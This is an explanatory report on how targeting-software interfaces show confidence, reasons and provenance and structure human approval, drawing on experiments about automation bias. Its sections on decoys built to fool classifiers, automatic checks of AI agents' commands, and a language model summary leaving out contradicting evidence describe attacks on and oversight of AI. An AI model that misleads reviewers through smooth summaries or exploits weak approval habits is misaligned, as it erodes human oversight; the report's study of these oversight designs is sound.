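On an operator's screen, the same yellow box can mark a launcher that three sensors picked up this morning or a vague shape in last week's satellite picture. To help the operator decide how far to trust each recommendation, an interface can show how likely the label is to be right, why the software chose it, and where and when the evidence was collected. Researchers have tested some of these displays in simulations, mostly with students. The added information often made people quicker or more willing to agree, but it seldom helped them catch wrong recommendations.

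### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is a number a system gives to indicate how likely its output is to be right. Scores are calibrated if they match the results over many cases so that, for example, 90 per cent of objects scored at 90 per cent have the right label. A single case cannot show whether a score was accurate, because an output scored at 90 per cent should still be wrong one time in ten.

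Engineers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort detections into groups with similar scores and find the gap in each group between the average score and the share that were correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum of (group's share of all detections × gap)

Here is an invented test of 1,000 detections:

| Average score | Detections | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
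|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 |
| 80% | 300 | 65% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 60% | 200 | 50% | 10 points | 2.0 |

The weighted gaps add up to an error of 9 percentage points. This system is overconfident, since its scores are too high in every group, but the formula uses only the size of each gap and would give the same result if the scores were too low by the same amounts.

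A low calibration error can also hide mistakes that cancel out. Suppose objects with a score of 80 per cent have the right label 90 per cent of the time in desert and 70 per cent of the time in forest. If half of these objects in the test data come from each, the average is 80 per cent and the error is zero, although the score is too low in desert and too high in forest. A calibrated score can also be useless. If 15 per cent of flagged objects are valid targets, software that gives every one a score of 15 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help an operator choose between them.

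### Why scores drift

A confidence score is reliable only when conditions resemble those in which the classifier was tested. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) states that current target-classification algorithms perform poorly in complex, changing environments that training data cannot fully represent. Part of the reason is that an ordinary image classifier divides its score among a fixed list of labels. If its developers never included water tankers, it may label a tanker "missile launcher" with a score of 90 per cent. That score means only that the tanker looks more like a launcher than like anything else on the list.

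Deception can do more damage, because an enemy can build decoys designed to fool the model. Suppose 100 detections score 95 per cent, and 95 of them are real launchers. If the enemy then sets out 100 decoys that get the same score, only 95 of the 200 detections are real, or about 48 per cent, but the screen still shows 95 per cent. Engineers could recalibrate the score with recent results from the same area, but somebody would first have to establish which targets were real, and that may be hard to do from pictures of burnt wreckage.

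### Why most flagged objects can be wrong

Even without decoys or new terrain, a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when valid targets are rare. Suppose software scans 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 are valid targets. It flags 90 per cent of the valid targets (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95 per cent of the other objects unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 900 valid targets and 4,950 of the other 99,000 objects. Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged objects, about 15 per cent, are valid targets.

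| Valid targets in 100,000 objects | Specificity | Valid targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

A supplier could truthfully call the first version 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 objects correctly. An officer might take this to mean that a flagged object has a 95 per cent chance of being a valid target, when the chance is 15 per cent.

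In the last row, the better version is used in a district where valid targets are ten times rarer, and more than half of its flags are wrong even though the software has not changed. An interface should therefore show the chance that a flagged object is valid in the area where the operator is working. That requires an estimate of how common valid targets are there, which in wartime may be little better than a guess, so a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure.

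### Whether confidence scores help the reviewer

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested a confidence score that was calibrated by design. In a simulation, 131 students in Australia each completed 200 missions, choosing which of two unmanned vehicles to send to a search area. A program called the Recommender proposed a vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 recommendations with the high label were right, as were 30 of the 50 with the low label.

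The students who saw the confidence labels used them, but did no better overall than those who did not see them. They rejected 74 per cent of the wrong recommendations labelled low and 64 per cent of those labelled high. Their correct decisions took 12.0 seconds when confidence was low and 10.3 seconds when it was high. In every 100 missions, they caught about 15 of the 20 errors labelled low and 3 of the 5 labelled high. Their total of 18 out of 25 was about the same as that of the students without labels.

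*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) also reports no benefit from confidence estimates, in a simulation where people steered a ship away from collisions with the help of an automated adviser. By contrast, Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on ice forming on aircraft in flight, in which pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of the pilots who saw the changing confidence rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

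A calibrated score can still help a team divide its time. With the Recommender's labels, a reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of finding an error in a low-confidence recommendation and a 10 per cent chance in a high-confidence one. A team that cannot check everything thoroughly would find more errors by starting with the low-confidence group. But a successful decoy gets a high score, so it would be among the recommendations that reviewers examine least.

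### Numbers, words, dots and blurred icons

A designer who decides to show uncertainty also has to choose a format.

| Format | Example | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 75% | Easy to compare between objects | Suggests more precision than the tests support |
| Word | "Somewhat confident" | Quick to read | Two operators may take it to mean different percentages |
| Frequency | Eight of ten dots filled | Easier for people who find percentages hard | Rounding can turn 96 per cent into ten out of ten |
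| Graphic | A blurred icon | Takes no extra space | The operator may not know how much blur means how much doubt |

The experiments do not show that any one format is clearly best. *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty* (2002) describes a simulated radar task in which people who saw only blurred icons did as well as people who also saw probabilities, and better on some measures. Bartlett and McCarley tested a numerical rating, a likelihood ratio and a percentage in a task where people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots. Tatasciore and colleagues report that none of the three improved people's use of the advice they were given.

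Where the information appears also matters. In the simulated army map described in *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control*, users had better situation awareness with a written label than with a dot that showed its details only when they hovered over it. The study had few participants, so the finding is tentative.

In two experiments with professionals, showing uncertainty had a side effect more worrying than a poor choice of format. In one, *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), 22 experienced air traffic operators identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. Half of them had a display in which line thickness showed how accurate each sensor reading was, shaded circles showed uncertain positions, and each track had a quality value between 0 and 1. These operators labelled more aircraft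 "hostile" or "suspect" than the other half did, and gave them higher priority. They needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification but were not significantly more accurate.

The paper suggests that experts assume the worst when they see uncertainty and safety is at stake. In air defence, the worst case is usually an attacker that the crew ignores, so this habit may protect them. For someone reviewing a strike on a building, the worst case may be a family inside, and treating uncertainty as a sign of a threat would lead to the wrong decision.

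In the other experiment, Gardony and colleagues tested 36 active-duty US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the results of 29. A figure in friendly, enemy or blended camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, with a box around it like those in targeting software. In some rounds, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the estimated chance that the figure was an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

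There was little evidence that the estimates changed the overall error rate, but they affected which errors the soldiers made. When a distant figure wore unblended camouflage and was marked only with a box, an estimated 18 per cent of the soldiers' "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38 per cent of their "friendly" answers. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution about answering "enemy" to training against friendly fire. The caution disappeared with both the dots and the bar. With the dots, an estimated 33 per cent of "enemy" answers were wrong. The ranges around the 18 and 33 per cent figures overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain. But outside the simulation, a wrong "enemy" answer could lead a soldier to shoot someone on the same side.

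### Showing the system's reasons

A score gives no indication of what the software may have overlooked. The most widely used guide to showing reasons in military interfaces is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels correspond to the three kinds of knowledge in situation awareness. Applied to the lorry by the warehouse, they might look like this:

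| Level | What the interface shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and plan | Labelled "missile launcher"; proposed as a target |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Long cylinder on the chassis; parked beside two military vehicles; trees block part of the view |
| 3 | Projected outcome and uncertainty | Likely to leave within 20 minutes; 62 per cent confidence; model untested on covered lorries |

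Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, also place the system's past performance and known limitations at level 3. This information would give the reviewer the best warning of a mistake, but only if the developers know where the model fails.

The US Army has applied the model to equipment in development. Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, describe an interface for crews who command robotic combat vehicles and a plan to test it on 14 mock-up crew stations. Its additions included a route planner that let the crew compare routes. The programme aimed for at least a 25 per cent improvement in the crew's understanding of what the vehicles were doing and why. Although this aim is reasonable, a crew can understand the software's reasons without noticing that one of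 them is false.

The vehicle-choice experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues tested this directly. Each student did half of the missions with a plain display, roughly level 1, and half with a fuller one covering all three levels. The best vehicle depended on travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot it, each weighted differently, and on conditions such as rain along the route. The fuller display had a bar graph for each factor, with a symbol above the bar for every condition the Recommender had taken into account. If it had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing, so a student could see the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

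| | Plain display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The fuller display made students faster, reduced their workload and raised their trust. It also made them better at telling right advice from wrong, on the measure that combines the first two rows. All of that improvement came from accepting more correct advice. The rate at which they caught wrong advice barely changed, even though the display made the errors visible. The experiment therefore gives no support for expecting reasons to prevent wrongful strikes, as a commander might if told only that they improve accuracy.

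The plain display did not help the students much either. Going by the first two rows, they made the right choice on about 83 per cent of missions with the plain display, the same as in 20 practice missions with no advice. With the fuller display, they made the right choice on about 87 per cent.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether people pay closer attention to reasons they have asked for. Students chose the plain or the fuller display for each mission. They chose the fuller one 41 per cent of the time, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more of their cash bonus. Having the choice did not improve their decisions. The paper also pools six of the group's experiments, including two that found no significant gain in accuracy. On average, reasons helped people accept correct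 advice but did not help them reject wrong advice, and made them more inclined to agree.

Other teams' results on showing reasons vary. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which people who saw reasons accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice more often. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people caught fewer errors when they saw more of the reasoning.

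The variation may depend partly on how suspicious people already are. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants knew before each set of missions how reliable the advice would be. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the fuller reasons helped participants reject wrong advice when reliability was low but not when it was high. If the same applies to targeting, reasons will help least with an accurate system, whose users are least inclined to check.

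### Explanations that persuade without informing

The Recommender's designers knew its rules and could display them. An image classifier has millions of adjustable values and no rules that a person could read, so a separate program has to work out an explanation. A global explanation describes general patterns in the model's output, such as a higher score for "missile launcher" when the picture contains a long cylinder. A feature attribution estimates how much each part of one picture contributed to the result, and might highlight the cylinder. A counterfactual gives a small change that would alter the label, such as removing the cylinder. A what-if tool lets the operator make such changes and see how the score changes.

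All of these explanations describe the model, and a model can be wrong for reasons that look sensible. If it misclassifies a water tanker as a missile launcher because of the tank's shape, a faithful attribution will highlight the tank and not the hose that could help an operator recognize the tanker. An operator who sees the highlighted tank under the label "missile launcher" may find the label more convincing.

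An explanation helps the operator judge whether a recommendation is correct only if it tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose 80 per cent of recommendations are correct. If a convincing explanation accompanies 90 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, seeing it raises the probability that the recommendation is correct to 92 per cent. If it accompanies 90 per cent of both, the probability stays at 80 per cent, and any confidence the operator gains from it is unjustified. Developers could measure how often convincing explanations accompany correct and wrong recommendations before putting them on a screen.

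Pharmer and colleagues had better results when they explained the adviser's rules in advance. In an earlier study, people had followed its advice less often than its accuracy warranted, particularly when it told them to turn left, against the usual rule for passing another ship. The new version of the adviser gave some weight to that rule, and its users knew this. They followed its advice more readily and steered more safely. However, both the adviser and the instructions had changed, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

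Some explanations have little effect on how often people agree with an AI. In a civilian experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that participants agreed with the AI 59 per cent of the time without fairness explanations and 57 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The measure combines agreement with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether people became better at telling one from the other.

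### Dashboards and conversations

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting the same explanations. The 57 participants had experience with AI but were not drone crews. Each reviewed 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones, and the software was right about 14 of them. One group saw only the software's verdicts. A second group could also open a dashboard of charts, and a third could question a language model that summarised the same material in plain English. Participants judged each alert before and after using their interface.

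| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correction rate | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Resistance rate | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but mainly by getting people to agree with software that was usually right. Someone who agreed with every verdict would have scored 70 per cent, almost as high as the average for participants who used a dashboard or a conversation. When the software contradicted a correct first judgement, people who talked to the language model kept that judgement only 11 per cent of the time (the resistance rate), yet they rated the explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group did.

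Nguyen and colleagues think coherent prose may make uncertainty less noticeable, while charts and raw data encourage people to look for themselves. This is plausible, but the significance tests compared all three groups at once and did not establish a difference between the conversation and the dashboard. Individual results also varied widely. There is clearer evidence that both explanations lowered resistance among people whose task was to find the software's mistakes.

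### Where the evidence came from and how old it is

Provenance is where a piece of information came from, how old it is and who last checked it. Unlike an explanation of the model, it directs the operator to evidence outside the model. A panel for the lorry might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the label | Drone video, classified by software |
| Time of the observation | Today, 10:40 |
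| Other support | Intercepted call, yesterday, 18:15 |
| Last human check | Imagery analyst, today, 10:52; checked the vehicle's shape only |
| Record of the building | Warehouse; based on a satellite picture from six years ago |
| Contradicting evidence | Report from last month that water deliveries start here |

The entry for the human check lists what the analyst examined. Without that, a commander might assume the analyst had also confirmed who owned the lorry. The panel needs the dates of both the observation and the last edit, because a clerk who corrects a spelling mistake can make a six-year-old record look new.

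Cha and colleagues reproduce a list of techniques for showing provenance that includes linking to sources, marking exceptions and corrections, and representing uncertainty. Marking corrections is useful for targeting because an analyst who withdraws a report may not know which recommendations already rely on it.

The age of the data matters in different ways for different targets. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) asked people playing a foot soldier in a simulation to shoot only enemies. Participants shot fewer friends with a hand-held map of friendly positions than without help. Another 24 people then used the map with a ten-second delay. They shot significantly more friends than those with a live map, and warning them about the delay did not restore the map's benefit.

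If the interface shows only that the data are ten seconds old, the operator has to work out how far the object could have moved. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 metres in that time, and a lorry at 50 kilometres an hour covers 139 metres. The interface could multiply the object's likely top speed by the age of the report and draw a circle of that radius around the last known position. After ten minutes, the lorry's circle would have a radius of more than eight kilometres, and the operator could see at once that the old position was no longer a target.

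A building's use can change even though its location doesn't, as with the school at Minab, where press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. No formula gives the right age limit for such records, but a display could at least show the date of the last observation next to the label and flag any record that nobody has checked within a set period.

People may also be more willing to approve a recommendation simply because they can see where it came from. This could explain why adding source data closed the gap between AI and human intelligence in *Black Box Warfare*.

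### What one combined score hides

Targeting software often combines several sources into one identification. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) lists four difficulties in doing so. Each piece of evidence is imprecise, and the software may be unable to tell which object a report refers to, especially when two vehicles pass close together. Sources may also conflict, and the object may not be on the list of possibilities.

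A transferable belief model can assign belief to a group of possibilities, such as "launcher or tanker", without dividing it between them. It can therefore distinguish a lack of evidence from strong evidence on both sides. If the screen then shows only "50 per cent launcher", the operator can't tell whether to request another picture because evidence is lacking or find out which source is wrong because strong evidence conflicts.

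A combined score can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose that, before any reports arrive, a lorry has a 10 per cent chance of being a launcher (odds of 1 to 9). Three reports then identify it as a launcher, and each is four times as likely to appear if the lorry is a launcher as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the odds are multiplied by 4 three times and become 64 to 9, or 88 per cent. But if the second and third reports repeat the first, the odds should be multiplied by 4 only once, which gives 4 to 9, or 31 per cent.

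If three reports all come from the same drone video, the operator cannot detect this from the score, or even from a note that three sources agree. The provenance panel would have to show the shared origin. Analysts can lose track of it too, since a report that one agency copies from another may arrive with a new author and date.

### Summaries written by language models

Language models can reduce a long target folder to a paragraph, which would help a reviewer who has only a few minutes. But a summary can mislead even when every statement in it has a source. Suppose the folder contains the drone detection marked "possible launcher", the intercepted call in which someone mentions "the truck", and the report about water deliveries. A language model might write, "A missile launcher is parked at the warehouse. Intercepted communications support this."

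The summary omits the word "possible", the date of the call and the report about water. It also joins two facts that may be unrelated, since the caller could have meant any truck. Language models can also invent details, but a reviewer who checks the folder has a fair chance of noticing that a report number is invented. A missing report is harder to notice because the paragraph reads smoothly without it.

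The language model in the drone experiment used the same explanations as the dashboard, but its users still resisted very little of the wrong advice. In targeting, the operator may have no dashboard to compare with the model's summary. A safer design would link each sentence of the summary to its source passage, keep the original wording and date of any doubt, and list the documents left out. Someone would still have to open the links to check the summary. Asking a second language model to argue against the recommendation might bring back the water report, though a similar model could also leave it out.

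### The cost in reading time

Every added cue takes time to read. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word list of reasons and a 60-word provenance panel together take 30 seconds. That is 5 per cent of a ten-minute review, but more than 40 per cent of the 72 seconds available per decision if 20 people worked at the US Army's hoped-for pace.

The experiments appear to contradict this. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in most studies, fuller reasons leave decision times unchanged or shorten them. Graphics may be part of the explanation, since a person can take in a bar chart faster than a paragraph. But the students who decided a second faster caught no more errors, so some may have used the reasons as grounds to agree instead of checking them. A display that got people to check more would probably slow them down.

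When space and time are short, the best candidates for permanent display are brief cues that could lead an operator to reject a recommendation, such as the age of the newest picture and a mark where sources disagree. Operators can click to see feature attributions and full histories. Contradicting evidence should be visible without a click, because the students who could choose their display did not open the fuller one more often when the stakes were higher.

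## How the approval step is built

Since extra information seldom led people to reject wrong recommendations, designers have also tried changing what operators must do before approving a recommendation. One such change is friction, a deliberate step or delay that makes the operator think first, such as a 30-second wait or a question that needs a written answer. Less visible features also matter, including what happens if the operator does nothing and how much work it takes to reject a recommendation.

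### What a click commits the operator to

Awesome Capital (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, on what a Maven user does after detecting something to target, "Left click, right click, left click." Flecto's summary of the demonstration describes a one-click nomination that puts the target on a board, where it moves through columns from "deliberate" to "complete". These clicks begin the process, but a commander still has to approve the strike.

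Palantir can automate parts of its platform so that once a person approves a target, the software connects the sensor to the weapon, according to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, which draws on conversations with the company in May 2026. In one example, the software sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on from a phone or tablet.

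The pilot in that example is formally another human check, but can verify little if given only a position and a target type. The soldier may also have approved more readily, believing that the pilot would look again. Labelling the button "Send to aircraft for attack" instead of "Approve" would make the effect of pressing it clearer to the soldier.

### Doing nothing and saying no

The default is what happens to a recommendation if the operator does nothing. If recommendations expire unless someone approves them, an overloaded team will miss targets. If they go ahead unless someone objects, the same team will carry out strikes that nobody reviewed.

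Reviewers may prefer the second kind of default. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on design workshops with 12 people who had experience marking exams. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves, which they found slow and frustrating. When they then designed their own interfaces, two of the four groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each answer and kept only a button to finish the whole task.

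One of the resulting designs has a "change grading" button but no "accept" button, to stop people from re-marking everything. This is reasonable for exams, where a student can complain about a wrong mark. On a targeting screen, it would count every unreviewed recommendation as approved. The workshops also recorded what people wanted and how they felt, but not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

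Rejecting a recommendation can also take more work than accepting it. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate how likely inmates are to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that when an official changes the system's estimate, a different person must validate the change. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend. The extra validation gives busy officials a reason to agree, but it may not be the main one, since the system does not show them how often it is wrong, and they may fear blame for releasing someone dangerous.

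A targeting interface that required a written justification only for rejections would make approval the easier choice. Designers could instead let reviewers reject with one click and require a reason and a second signature for approval. Tired reviewers might then reject sound recommendations to save effort, so someone should also check a sample of the rejections.

### Approval as a habit

The best figures on one-click approval come from a civilian product. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask users for permission before it runs a command on their computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure does not show how many dangerous ones users approve.

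According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one of the prompts they saw with an obviously dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time. Their catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

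Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had much less at stake than an officer approving a strike. Even so, the falling catch rate is evidence of the habit, which the military experiments were too short to reveal because each person made only ten or twelve decisions.

Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3 per cent of single commands. This may simply be because plans contain more to disagree with. But a targeting team could still benefit from making fewer decisions, each with enough evidence for the reviewer to form a view.

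### Judging before seeing the advice

On a judge-first screen, the operator looks at the evidence and records an answer before the software shows its own. The operator then gives a final answer. This order is meant to stop the software's label from shaping what the operator sees in the picture.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared this design with two others in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its advice immediately. Others either had to judge first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. Results for these three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

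| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With friction, people followed wrong advice a quarter less often, and their overall accuracy did not fall. They still did much worse when the advice was wrong than people without any AI did on the same cases. Participants rated the designs with friction as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but were not significantly less willing to use them. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so if an armed force let its operators vote on a design, they might choose one that leads them to miss more errors.

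Agudo and colleagues tested judge-first on its own. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. In the last case, an AI assessment contradicted the statements. Among people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66 per cent were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first.

The people who had judged first lost most of their advantage once they saw the wrong assessment and gave a final verdict. Only 43 per cent of them were then right, compared with 34 per cent of the others at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no benefit in the final verdicts. An interface that lets the final answer overwrite the first one therefore discards the more accurate judgement. It would be better to keep both answers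 and send any case where they differ to another person. Agudo and colleagues recommend something similar, in which an outside auditor or committee makes the final decision, but they did not test it.

Their results also support a "not enough information" button. In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first adopted the wrong assessment. Another 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, so the AI left many more people undecided than it persuaded. If a targeting screen offers only "approve" and "reject", an undecided officer must choose one, perhaps while a commander is waiting for a strike. A third button could put the recommendation on hold and send a specific question to an analyst. The hold would need a time limit after which the recommendation expires, or officers could use it to clear the queue without deciding anything.

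Judge-first review is harder to arrange in targeting than in these experiments, because an analyst who opens a picture of a lorry knows that the software has probably flagged it, even if the label is hidden. Mixing in vehicles that the software did not flag would weaken the hint, but analysts would have more pictures to review.

### Pauses, reasons and checklists

A timed pause is the easiest form of friction to build. In the food experiment, people could study the meal during the 30-second wait and form their own answer. A countdown that starts after the operator has decided doesn't give them that chance, and a busy operator may spend it answering messages.

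*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces required reasons and checklists to aviation and medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. It also warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

There is little direct evidence on how required reasons and checklists affect target review, but officers can complete both by rote. For example, an officer who has to justify 50 approvals can paste "confirmed visually" into all of them. A question whose answer changes from case to case, such as "When was the newest picture of this building taken?", is harder to answer by rote. The interface should also open the picture from the question. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking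 the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided.

The same paper cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forms of friction did not reduce bias from those recommendations, and they worked especially poorly for people who do not enjoy demanding mental work. This result should lower expectations of all these designs, and an armed force would have to test friction on its own staff, including those who find it tedious.

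### Arguing against the recommendation

A prompt to consider the opposite has the operator argue against the recommendation. For the supposed missile launcher, it might read, "If this were a harmless vehicle, what would you expect to see?" The operator would then have a reason to look for signs of a harmless vehicle, such as a hose.

A doctoral experiment with 156 participants tested three methods of this general kind on military cyber-intelligence tasks, alongside a control group that received no help. The methods were adversarial questioning, which challenges the conclusion, generating alternative scenarios, and using aids for reasoning about probability. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group. The methods helped more when the evidence was highly ambiguous.

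This is the most relevant evidence for any of the designs because the tasks were military, but the study needs to be replicated. Its 156 participants were divided among four conditions, with about 39 in each. The reported effect is 1.3 standard deviations, which would put the average person who faced the questions ahead of about 90 per cent of the control group. This effect is about twice that of friction on picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The gain in accuracy may also have come from participants accepting more good advice, as it did with Tatasciore and colleagues' fuller display.

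Software can produce the counter-arguments instead. It receives the recommendation and its evidence, looks for contradictions, and shows the operator its strongest objection. In the same doctoral project's exercises, which simulated attacks on the AI, analysts alone detected 46 per cent of attacks, the AI alone 39 per cent, and the two together 71 per cent. If their misses were unrelated, together they would detect 1 − (0.54 × 0.61), or about 67 per cent. The higher observed rate suggests that the analysts and the AI overlooked different attacks.

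In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the check let through. However, the danger was visible in the text of each command, as it is when a command deletes a database. An automatic check of targeting recommendations cannot discover that a warehouse has become a clinic if no record shows the change.

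Operators will also start to ignore a critic that objects too often. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the critic objects to 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones, it raises 16 justified objections and 98 unjustified ones. Operators who look into them will find a real problem about one time in seven. Designers could reduce the annoyance by making the critic cite, for each objection, a particular document or picture that the operator can check in seconds.

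### A second reviewer who cannot see the first answer

A second review is independent only if the interface hides the first reviewer's answer, name and comments until the second reviewer has finished. In the Spanish experiment, people who had seen a wrong assessment were much less accurate when they later gave their own judgement. A colleague's signature may have a similar effect, especially if the colleague outranks the reviewer.

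Adding independent reviewers cannot make up for missing evidence. If 30 of 100 wrong recommendations look sound to anyone who reads the folder, and each reviewer independently catches half of the other 70, one reviewer catches 35 and two catch about 52. Even ten reviewers would catch no more than 70. Giving the second reviewer a different source, such as newer imagery or a local expert's report, could expose some of the remaining 30.

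The second review also takes time from scarce staff. A team could reserve it for strikes near civilians, for cases where the first reviewer's judgment differs from the software's recommendation, and for a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the team would not learn how often the two match but are both wrong.

### One lorry on two screens

The software might label a water tanker a missile launcher with 90 per cent confidence. The tanker's hose is just visible at the edge of the video, and the target folder contains a month-old report that water deliveries start at the warehouse.

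| Stage | One-click approval | Judge-first screen |
|---|---|---|
| First view | Box, label and score appear with the video | Video appears without the label; the analyst must say what the vehicle is |
| Analyst's response | Sees a long cylinder and clicks "confirm" | Looks over the whole vehicle and writes "possibly a tanker, hose at rear" |
| Software's label | Already accepted | Appears now and conflicts with the analyst's answer |
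| Next step | Nomination goes forward as "confirmed by analyst" | Case goes on hold, and both answers stay on record |
| Next person | Specialist chooses a weapon | Second analyst sees the evidence but neither answer, and finds the water report |
| Result | Commander sees a confirmed launcher and approves | Recommendation rejected |

On the one-click screen, the commander or the targeting specialist could still open the folder and stop the strike. The analyst's confirmation makes that less likely, because it mostly repeats the label but looks like independent support for it.

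The judge-first screen would fail if the hose were outside the picture. The analyst might also write "launcher", the answers would match, and the case would go forward without a second review. A question that required the analyst to open the newest report about the warehouse might then catch the mistake. If there were no such report, both screens would present the tanker to the commander as a launcher. Judge-first guards against a misleading label, so other steps are needed to catch mistakes caused by misleading evidence.

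### Fewer checks when the software is confident

Applying every check to every recommendation is slow, so some researchers propose varying the number of checks. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College proposal by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, describes a controller that sets the amount of human involvement for each target. The controller bases this on the AI's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial.

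At maximum involvement, a person must verify the result of every stage, including the detection, the choice of weapon and the risk to civilians and friendly forces. At minimum involvement, software does all of this, and an officer reviews the target only at the end. At the moderate level, a person steps in if the AI's confidence or the risk assessment does not meet a strict threshold. A human always gives the final authorisation.

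The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. A risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules therefore apply, one for each pairing, and each has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The designer assigns each rule a result of 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum, and the controller takes the weighted average. If the four results were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the average would be 0.5. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement, above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate.

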